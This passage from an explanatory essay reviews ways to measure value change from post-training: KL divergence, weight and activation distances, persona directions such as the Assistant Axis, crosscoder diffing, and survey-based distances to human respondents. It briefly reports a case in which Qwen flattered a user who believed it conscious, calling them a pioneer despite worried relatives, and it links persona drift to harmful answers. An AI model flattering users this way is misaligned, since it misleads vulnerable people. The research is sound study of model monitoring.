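| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, L1 and L2 distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |

The result is surprising because the output measures, calculated on the new task alone, predicted how much the network would forget about clothing.

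The digit task also shows how two equally accurate models can differ in KL. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an image of an even digit. Suppose it starts with 10% on each of the ten digits. One solution puts 20% on each of the five even digits, for a reverse KL of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Another puts everything on 0, for a reverse KL of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning tends toward the lower-KL solution because it reinforces correct answers that the network already gives, roughly in their existing proportions. SFT trains the network toward whatever distribution its labels follow. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT labels chosen to minimise KL, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on the distribution the network ended up with.

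The R² of 0.96 comes from this toy network, however. In the experiments with language models, R² for forward KL was lower, at 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The "base model" in those experiments was an instruct model that had already been post-trained, so the results don't measure distance from a pretrained model. The experiments also measure forgetting by lower scores on tests of skill, which could miss a model that kept all its coding ability but reversed its view of immigration.

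Even for skills, the relation is less regular than the table suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game called Countdown. It compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with two forms of SFT, one using the model's own correct answers and the other using answers from a larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning again produced both less forgetting and a smaller KL. But across eighteen runs with the two smallest models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. That figure isn't directly comparable with an R² from a curved fit. The Countdown runs had KL values as high as 1,255 nats, but these outliers don't explain the weak relation, because the rank correlation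 across the eighteen runs is similar, at 0.54.

The problem is clearer when the two forms of SFT are compared, because the version with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations of model and task. On general knowledge, for example, the small Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points when trained on its own answers, but had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points when trained on the other model's. A Llama run with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing. KL separated reinforcement learning from SFT well but did not rank the SFT runs reliably. The tests for forgetting included two sets on safety, which is closer to values than arithmetic is, but the published loss is an average over all the tests.

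Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and in most settings the balance between learning and forgetting hardly changed. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on responses that the current model generates. Training without a KL penalty may therefore still leave the model close to where it started, but a developer has to measure the divergence to find out.

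### An opening phrase and a moral choice

Consider two models trained from the same reference model. The first learns to open its responses with a stock phrase, such as "Great question". The reference model used the phrase 1% of the time, and the new model uses it 99% of the time, on every prompt. The cost per prompt is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.50 nats

The second model keeps its old openings but reverses a moral choice. Asked whether to break a promise to a friend for personal gain, the reference model advised keeping the promise 90% of the time. The new model does so 10% of the time. On that prompt the cost is

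0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats

If such a choice comes up on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing else has changed, it adds 0.0018 nats to the average. The divergence from the harmless phrase is therefore about 2,500 times larger than the divergence from the reversed moral choice. Forward KL gives the same numbers, because the two probabilities swap places in both cases. Dividing by response length doesn't change the ratio if the responses are equally long. A developer who estimates the average from 1,000 random prompts also has a 37% chance of drawing no prompt with the moral choice, and would then measure no change.

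By definition, KL measures how much evidence an average response provides that it came from the trained model and not from the reference. A reader could identify the first model by its stock phrase almost immediately, but could go through hundreds of responses from the second without noticing anything. The example is extreme, but post-training does change style on nearly every prompt. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style, including tone, lists and other formatting.

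### Three repairs

A researcher can restrict the prompts to value-laden ones, replace the average over prompts with the maximum, or compare classes of answers instead of tokens. The table shows the results of these fixes for the two models, where only prompts that raise the moral choice count as value-laden.

| What KL compares | Opening phrase (nats) | Moral choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, average over all prompts | 4.50 | 0.0018 |
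| Tokens, value-laden prompts only | 4.50 | 1.76 |
| Tokens, maximum over prompts | 4.50 | 1.76 |
| Answer classes, average over all prompts | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Answer classes, value-laden prompts only | 0 | 1.76 |

Restricting the prompts keeps the change in moral choice from being averaged away, but the change in phrase still contributes 2.6 times as much KL. If one model made both changes independently, its KL on these prompts would be 6.26 nats, and only 28% of that would come from the choice. The researcher also has to know in advance which prompts matter, since questions about immigration and abortion would not reveal a new willingness to break promises.

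Taking the maximum avoids that guess. For a model with both changes, the moral prompt has a KL of 6.26 nats, and every other prompt has 4.50. But real changes in style are less uniform. A long coding answer with new formatting could easily exceed both figures, and the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to come from the prompt with the largest error. Sorting the prompts by KL and reading the responses at the top of the list makes more sense than reporting the maximum as a score.

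Comparing classes of answers removes the effect of phrasing. A judge sorts each model's responses into classes, such as "keep the promise" and "break it", and the researcher computes KL between the two sets of shares. Merging outputs into classes can never increase KL, so the token-level figure is an upper limit on the class-level one. It also limits how far any class's share can move, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(KL/2). If the KL for whole responses to a prompt is 0.02 nats, the share of responses taking any given stance has shifted by at most 10 percentage points, however the judge draws the classes. At 4.50 nats the limit is above 100 points, so it doesn't rule out a shift of any size.

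Computing KL over classes of responses requires more sampling and a judge to label the responses, and the judge makes mistakes. With three classes and 25 responses from each of two identical models, chance alone produces an average KL of about 0.08 nats; with 250 responses each, the average is about 0.008. The KL is infinite if the second model in the formula has no sampled responses in a class where the first has some, so researchers usually add a small count to every class. The labels also don't capture differences within a class. A model that opposes immigration because of housing costs would get the same label as one that opposes it out of ethnic hostility.

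Of the three repairs, only answer classes allow a comparison with people, because a survey gives shares of answers but not token probabilities. In the survey where 70% of people say yes, KL(human ‖ model) is 0.08 nats for the base model, 0.03 for C1 and 0.58 for C2. C1 and C2 had the same KL against the base model, 0.193 nats.

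## Distances in weights, activations and persona directions

A researcher who has two models' files can compare their weights or activations as well as their outputs. These comparisons range from the crudest, which gives one number for the whole network, to the most specific, which gives a model's position along a single named trait.

### Weights and raw activations

Weight distance treats the parameters of each checkpoint as one long list of numbers, θ for the trained model and θ₀ for the base model, and takes the length of the difference:

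W = ‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

A toy network shows why this number contains no information about a model's values. It has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into the output b · max(0, a · x).

| | a | b | Output for x = 1 | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weights swapped | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.69 |
| Sign of b flipped | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.20 |

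Swapping the weights leaves every output unchanged, yet it produces a distance 13 times larger than flipping the sign of b, which reverses every output. If positive outputs meant "yes", flipping b would turn each "yes" into a "no". The example exaggerates, because fine-tuning rarely rearranges a network as thoroughly as the swap does, but W still doesn't distinguish a change of opinion from a change of formatting.

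Activation distance runs both models on the same text and averages the gap between their vectors at a chosen layer:

A = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖

A at least depends on what the models do with a text, but it can grow when nothing of substance has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has longer activation vectors than its base model, even for concepts that the two share. For example, if (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4.8), the distance is 1.0 although the vector still points the same way. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it compares only directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), but it still combines differences in grammar, topic, tone and values. In the digit experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues, weight and activation distances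 predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

The choice of tokens to average A over also matters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, measured as the gap between the two classes in standard deviations, by 0.34 on average. For two models with checkpoints from every stage, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, copying activations at the question after the text transferred the change, while copying those at the text itself did not. Averaging A over the text alone would therefore have missed the tokens responsible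 for the change. Authorship is not a value, but a model could similarly keep representing a proposal as cruel while no longer objecting to it.

### Persona directions and projections

A persona direction gives the comparison a subject. It is the mean activation when the model expresses a trait or role, minus the mean activation when it does not:

v = mean(h | trait expressed) − mean(h | trait not expressed)

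The projection of an activation h onto this direction is s = (h · v) / ‖v‖, which is how far h extends along v. Because s is signed, it shows whether a trait became stronger or weaker.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built a direction for "evil" from two sets of prompts, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. A judge model scored each response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that failed on either. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses in each set and subtracted one mean from the other. The only human input is a plain-language description of the trait. Lambert lists monitoring among the uses of the resulting direction.

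Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and training moves a model's average activation by (3, −1). The projection of the change onto the direction is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · (−1) = 1.0. The full change has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and the part perpendicular to the direction, (2.4, −1.8), has length 3.0. The projection leaves out 90% of the squared change, which could include a change in the model's views on immigration.

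Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a projection onto one trait's direction can miss more kinds of change, but a large projection is also more informative. In 5,000 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has a projection of 1/√5000, or 1.4%, of its length. A change with a projection of 30% has almost certainly affected something related to the trait.

A direction computed this way could reflect something that merely accompanies the trait, so researchers usually test it by steering. They add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and check whether the trait appears in the text.

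### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applied this method to 275 roles instead of traits, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered in their default character, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

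A judge model sorted the responses into those that fully played the role, those that played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that did not play it. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role play, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama.

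The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between every pair. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The models agreed less on later components, and Gemma's third was almost perpendicular to the other two models'. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

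*The Assistant Axis* defines the axis as a persona direction, the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean activation of all fully played roles. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The paper recommends using this direction instead of the first component, because that component might capture something else in another model.

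The result does not depend heavily on the list of roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used only five roles from the far end as the contrast and still built an assistant direction with a cosine similarity of 0.831 to the published axis. Language mattered more. The direction built in English had a similarity of 0.918 with those built in high-resource languages but only 0.713 with those built in low-resource ones, so an English axis works less well for conversations in languages with little training text.

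The axis also captures only part of the variation in the activations. On ordinary assistant responses, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. The rest probably reflects content and syntax. The traits closest to the assistant's end of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, while those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These mostly describe a manner of speaking, so a model could reverse its stance on abortion in the same calm, methodical voice and hardly move along the axis.

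### Drift within conversations

The researchers next measured the three target models' positions on the axis over long conversations. Three frontier models alternated as the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed close to their default position in coding and writing help, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

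The model's drift mostly followed the user's latest message rather than building up gradually. A regression on the content of 15,000 user messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model at the assistant end. Disclosures of distress, demands that the model describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away from that end. Conversations drift largely because users keep sending messages that move the model away, although earlier turns also shape what users write next.

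The researchers tested whether position predicts bad behaviour by assigning the model a role, asking an unrelated question, and then making a harmful request. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Responses at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. At the far end, the outcome depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

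These positions came from assigned roles. The evidence on drift that nobody asked for comes from case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. As the projection fell, Qwen went from hedging to telling the user that they were a pioneer, even after the user had mentioned worried relatives. These cases don't show how often a low projection accompanies such behaviour among real users.

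In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of such a shift in Gemma 3 4B using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Some features switched the model between detached assistance and an immersed, theatrical voice. These features sometimes became active in the default setting when a user expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered the theatrical state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues regard the state as a feature-level counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

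### The base model on the same text

*The Assistant Axis* repeated its analysis on the public base version of Gemma 2 27B. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model. Unrelated directions in a space this large would score close to zero, so the two models organise the roles in much the same way.

Role vectors matched even more closely, with similarities above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than the match between the components. Average activations usually share a large common part whatever the role, and the researchers seem to have compared the role vectors without subtracting it. For example, (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though they differ from their shared part, (100, 0), in opposite directions. The researchers did subtract the average before computing the components.

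In both cases the post-trained model wrote the text. The researchers fed its role-played responses to the base model and recorded the activations. This shows that the base model already distinguishes characters such as a bard and a consultant, along nearly the same directions as the assistant. It doesn't show which characters the base model would write on its own, how often it would write them, or where its own text would fall on the axis.

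Role play by an assistant may also be a poor stand-in for a base model's characters. Danilov and colleagues compared the features active when the model answered as itself, played a role, and wrote a story. At the middle of the three layers they examined, role play shared 44 features with the assistant, and story writing shared 7. A role played by the assistant therefore seems to keep much more of the assistant than a character in a story does. The speakers that a base model simulates are probably closer to the characters in a story.

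A steering experiment avoids part of the problem, because the base model writes its own text. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the activations of base Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Both models described more supportive professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual purposes when steered toward the assistant end. So the axis affects what a base model writes, and before post-training it is more about helpful people than about AI.

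Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions from the base model's writing. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published pretraining checkpoints, and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Since a base model doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex in the third person and let the model continue. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from the base model still steered the final assistant. A trait learned from writing about Alex can thus carry over to the assistant, even if the assistant shares few other features with characters in stories. After supervised fine-tuning, the same steering produced less impoliteness, but its effect on evil and sycophancy fell only after DPO. Reinforcement learning reduced these effects little further.

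Persona directions also rotate during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The earliest directions in OLMo had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. If a later checkpoint shifts by 10 units along its own sycophancy direction, a researcher who measures that shift along a direction with a similarity of 0.3 will record 3 units. A falling projection can therefore mean that the trait has weakened or that the model now represents it differently. Extracting the direction again at each checkpoint and reporting projections on both the old and new directions would separate the two cases.

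### Whether the axis measures distance from humans

The Assistant Axis measures distance from the trained assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* describes persona directions in general as offsets from the assistant. Treating movement away from the assistant as a return to the human-like prior is a further inference. It is appealing because post-training created the assistant and most of the other roles come from human writing.

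If the prior means the characters that a base model can simulate, the axis doesn't measure distance from it, because the consultants near the assistant belong to the base model's repertoire as much as the bards at the far end. If the prior means living people, they appear at both ends of the axis. Engineers and analysts lie close to the assistant, while hermits and pilgrims lie far away, alongside ghosts, whales and leviathans. A model that moves from the consultant's position to the hermit's has therefore moved just as far toward the leviathan's. If the prior means the distribution of human text, a researcher would first have to find where ordinary human writing falls on the axis, and the role-play experiments do not provide that.

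Steering confirms that the end farthest from the assistant has no fixed human character. When the researchers steered the post-trained models away from the assistant, Qwen often invented a human life, with a birthplace and years of work experience. Gemma rarely did so and more often adopted nonhuman identities. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

A direction with a human pole could be built by taking the model's mean activation on people's answers to a set of questions and subtracting its mean activation on the assistant's answers. Projecting onto this direction would measure likeness to human answers, but the result would reflect spelling mistakes and sentence length as well as values. It would still measure how the model represents human text, because people themselves have no activations to compare.

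### Inner similarity and human judgment

People can, however, judge which things are alike. Representational similarity analysis uses these judgments to compare minds and networks that have no common coordinates. The researcher takes a set of items, records how similar people find each pair, computes the similarity of the model's activations for the same pairs, and correlates the two lists. In a made-up example with three words:

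| Pair | People | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness and fairness | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Kindness and wealth | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fairness and wealth | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | −0.76 |

The base model rates every pair as more similar than people do, but its pattern is the same, so its correlation is almost perfect. A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of activations directly. If X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same items, one item per row and with column means removed, then

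CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

Neither measure detects reflection, which is a serious gap when comparing values because a model may agree with people about which acts are alike but disagree about which are good. If rescuing a child sits at +2 on a line, keeping a promise at +1 and theft at −2, reversing all the signs leaves the distances between the acts unchanged. Both measures would then report a perfect match, although the reversed line could belong to an agent that prefers theft.

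Post-training often brings the similarities between a model's word activations closer to human judgments of word meaning. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 models on 2,539 triplets in which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They took the model's choice to be the word whose activation had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's activation. The table gives the share of triplets on which each model, at its best layer, agreed with the human majority. An average person agreed with the majority on 0.82 of triplets.

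| Model | Base, activations | Post-trained, activations | Post-trained, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OpenELM 450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | none valid |

Post-training moved the Qwen models away from their base models and toward people, and it did not significantly reduce agreement with people in any model. The smallest Qwen matched people well in its activations but did worse than guessing when asked directly. How clearly a model favoured one word was only weakly related to how much people disagreed, with correlations below 0.4. A model can therefore reach the human average on this test without reproducing the spread of human opinion.

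Other comparisons point the opposite way. In an early test of Meta's LLaMA, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that instruction tuning made the model's attention patterns slightly less like human attention. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened across generations of Qwen. These results can all be true, since a network may arrange word meanings as people do and still choose differently from them. Conversely, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed fairly well with people on individual judgments, but that their similarity structures correlated with human ones far less than people's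 did with each other (0.75 to 0.85).

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) extracted a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values and compared the directions with one another. Values that Schwartz places in the same group tended to have similar directions, as his theory predicts, but some relations between values conflicted with the structure found in humans.

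Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They used short scenarios to build directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme. In all seven base models, the projections separated posts about each theme from posts about ordinary social conventions, although in the weakest cases only slightly better than chance. Post-training increased this separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five themes in Qwen 2.5 7B.

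The human labels here record what a post is about. A model that separates posts about authority from other posts recognises the theme as the annotators do, whether it favours obedience or rebellion. There is also no corresponding figure for people, so greater separation doesn't necessarily make a model more human. Steering links the directions more closely to values. Adding them to the models' activations shifted answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme. Post-training made Llama and Mistral more responsive to steering and Qwen less so. Even this evidence relies on the questionnaire to connect activations to values.

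### Comparing two models feature by feature

All these methods need a researcher to decide beforehand which trait or theme to look for. Model diffing instead searches for whatever differs between two models. One common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each text x it computes a single set of feature strengths fⱼ(x), but learns a separate direction dⱼ for each model:

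h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,base  
h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,chat

(each sum also has a constant term). If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The usual score is

Δⱼ = ½ · ( 1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖) )

which is 0.5 when both directions have the same length. With lengths of 2 for chat and 0.1 for base, the score is 0.975, and Minder and colleagues count features above 0.9 as "chat-only".

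They also found that many such features in Gemma 2 2B were not new. The standard training penalty grows with the length of every direction, so it can push a weak base direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. It can also cause the same concept to be expressed through other features in the base model. To detect both errors, they tested how well each supposedly new feature helped reconstruct the base model's activations. A different crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their length, largely avoided the problem. The new features that remained included several for refusal, each responding to different triggers, as well as ones for false information and for personal questions to the model. Tokens that mark the turns of a chat were also involved, which fits Laubrock's finding that the change lies after the text.

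Features for refusal are closer to values than a raw distance is, because researchers can read each one, test it by steering and trace it to the prompts that activate it. Later crosscoders find relevant features more reliably. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) recovered features relevant to behaviour in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models it was tested on, compared with six for an earlier method. Success is harder to check for full post-training, which changes many behaviours at once and leaves no known list of changes to check against. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extended the method to models with no common base, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each of these methods produces a list of differences, but the number of differences doesn't measure distance in values, because a feature for bullet points would count as much as one for refusing to help with a crime.

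## Value surveys and the distance to human respondents

Researchers can ask people, a base model and its post-trained version the same survey questions, then measure the post-trained model's distance from humans and from its base in the same units.

### From answers to a value profile

The World Values Survey (WVS) has studied people's values and beliefs since 1981. Its interviewers talk with respondents and record each answer as a number, most often on a scale from 1 to 10 (Libovický 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). OpinionQA, the question set Santurkar and colleagues used, draws on Pew Research Center polls of Americans, so it can compare a model with groups such as Democrats or Republicans but not with people in other countries.

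*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) combines two questionnaires built on Schwartz's theory. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 specific values, such as "social order" or "an exciting life", which fall into ten types under the theory. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read about a person who holds a value and judge that person.

The WVS doesn't sort its questions by Schwartz's values, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models read each of 242 questions and name the values it involves. They kept the labels that a majority chose, and turned the answer options into numbers from 0 to 1. On a question about the importance of friends, "very important" counts as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A respondent's score on a value is the average over all questions with that label. For example,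 someone with 1.00, 0.66 and 0.33 on three questions about security gets 0.66 for security. The averages for the ten values make up the respondent's value profile.

Some of the labels may be wrong. All five models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for people close to oneself, looks like a better fit. Their agreement shows only that they interpreted the question similarly, and four of the five were also among the models under study. The same labels apply to people and models, so a bad label doesn't create a gap between them by itself. But it changes what the gap means, because a high score for stimulation may partly reflect that a model rated friends as important.

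Each person answers the survey once. To get a distribution from each model, the researchers asked all 242 questions in 625 situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. This took 151,250 queries per model. Each situation produces one profile, so a model is represented by 625 profiles and a country by its respondents' profiles. The published scoring formulas also differ slightly, because the one for people averages the items, while the one for models adds them with a plus or minus sign. Unless the researchers also put both on one scale, which the formulas don't show, part of any difference between the human and model averages would come from the different formulas.

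### Distances between people and models

The simplest distance is the mean squared difference, which compares average answers. If h is the human average on question q and m the model's average, both scaled from 0 to 1, then over Q questions

MSD = (1/Q) · Σ_q ( m_q − h_q )²

A model that averages 0.8 on a question where people average 0.5 contributes a squared difference of 0.09. MSD doesn't account for how much people disagree. KL divergence between the shares of answers does, but it doesn't account for the order of the options.

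The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, takes both into account. The 2-Wasserstein version, W₂, squares the length of each move, averages the squares and takes the root. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions on one scale, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the cheapest way of moving the answers gives an exact formula:

W₂² = ( μ₁ − μ₂ )² + ( σ₁ − σ₂ )²

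Suppose people's scores for a value have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while a model's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

W₂² = 0.3² + 0.15² = 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125

so W₂ is 0.335, and the difference in means accounts for 80% of its square. If training moved the model's mean to 0.5 without widening its spread, MSD would fall to zero, but W₂ would still be 0.15.

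The KL divergence between the same two curves is 2.0 nats with the model first and 24.1 nats with people first, because the model's narrow curve puts almost no probability on most of the answers that people give. W₂ is the same in both directions and is measured in the units of the scale, which makes it easier to compare with the distance between two countries.

Zhang and colleagues apply the ten-dimensional version, where each μ is a list of ten means and each Σ a table of the variances and covariances of the ten values:

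W₂² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + Tr( Σ_m + Σ_h − 2 (Σ_m^½ Σ_h Σ_m^½)^½ )

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. When only one value is measured, the second term becomes σ_m² + σ_h² − 2σ_mσ_h. This equals (σ_m − σ_h)², the squared difference in standard deviations that appears in the simpler formula.

Treating people's scores as Gaussian hides differences in the shape of their distribution, because the formula uses only means, variances and covariances. If half a population scores 0.3 on tradition and the other half 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2. The formula puts this population at zero distance from a bell-shaped one with the same mean and standard deviation, although the first is split into two camps and the second consists mostly of moderates.

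### The gap between 106 models and 95,000 people

The largest W₂ distance between national groups is 0.484, and most of the models are farther than that from even their closest country. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 91.9% of the squared gap between models and people to differences in their means. The typical model therefore differs from people mainly in its average priorities and only slightly in how much its answers vary.

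Zhang and colleagues report that models' answers vary less than people's. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller total variance than any national group. They take this as a sign that models have compressed human diversity into a narrow core. But the human variance comes from differences between people, while each model's variance comes from its own answers across 625 situations. A single person who answered the survey in 625 imagined situations might also vary less than a nation. A fairer test would compare the model with one respondent interviewed many times, or ask the model to answer in the role of many different people.

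The researchers also measured the straight-line distance from each model's average profile to the global human average. For comparison, the average distance between humans was 0.527. The researchers then sorted the respondents into five groups by their profiles. The smallest group, the "Dynamic Challengers", contains 10.5% of people and has high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction.

| Average profile | Distance from the global human average |
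|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| "Dynamic Challengers" | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as being at the edge of the human range in one place and outside it in another. Both descriptions come from a map made with UMAP, which reduces ten dimensions to two. UMAP is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts larger distances, so a gap on the map may not correspond to a gap in the original space.

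The ten-dimensional distances also don't show whether a model falls outside the human range. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of six listed models that lie closer to the human average than the Dynamic Challengers, a group of people, do. But a distance of 0.6 from the average could put a model where many people lie or where nobody does, depending on the direction. To check, a researcher could measure the model's distance to the nearest respondents and compare it with the distance between respondents and their own nearest neighbours.

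Most of the leading closed models are closest to the Dynamic Challengers, which the paper describes as a group with an extreme orientation toward power. But none of the twelve closed models listed has power among its three highest values, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this closeness that the models favor power. Stimulation is the highest value for nine of them, and it is one of the two values whose scores include the question about friends.

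### Base models and their tuned versions on the map

The published figures give the distance from the human centre on the two-dimensional map for 24 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, 18 Qwen and 6 Llama. Tuning moved 11 models nearer to the human centre and 13 farther away. Nine of the 18 Qwen models ended up farther away, although the paper says that tuning shifts Qwen almost directly toward the human reference.

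The paper also lists a "shift" for each pair, which is the difference between the base and tuned models' distances from the human centre, not the distance between the two models. Llama 2 7B, for example, goes from 4.023 to 3.843, a shift of 0.180. But two points at those distances from a common centre can be anywhere from 0.180 to 7.866 apart, depending on their directions from it. Tuning therefore left Llama 2 about as far from people as before, but it may still have changed the model's values considerably.

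Zhang and colleagues reran the same models with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, so that the models would write out some reasoning before answering. The table gives the distance from the human centre for five of the pairs, with the base model before the arrow and the tuned model after it.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.11 → 6.59 | 2.08 → 6.05 |
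| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.41 → 10.60 | 6.72 → 3.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.62 → 1.80 | 4.04 → 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.26 → 4.87 | 3.09 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 → 7.74 | 4.06 → 5.41 |

When five words were added to the prompt to ask for reasoning, instruction tuning moved 17 of the 24 models nearer to the human centre, compared with 11 without the addition. The direction of the move reversed in 12 of the 24 pairs. Some of these reversals may come from distortions in the map, so the comparison should be repeated in ten dimensions. Until then, the figures don't support a general claim that tuning moves models toward people or away from them.

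### Whether the answers hang together

Distances between average answers treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to say that mothers of small children should stay at home. Suppose half of a population agrees with both statements and the other half disagrees with both. Two models each agree with each statement half the time, so both match the population's averages. Model X answers the two questions independently, while model Y always agrees with exactly one statement.

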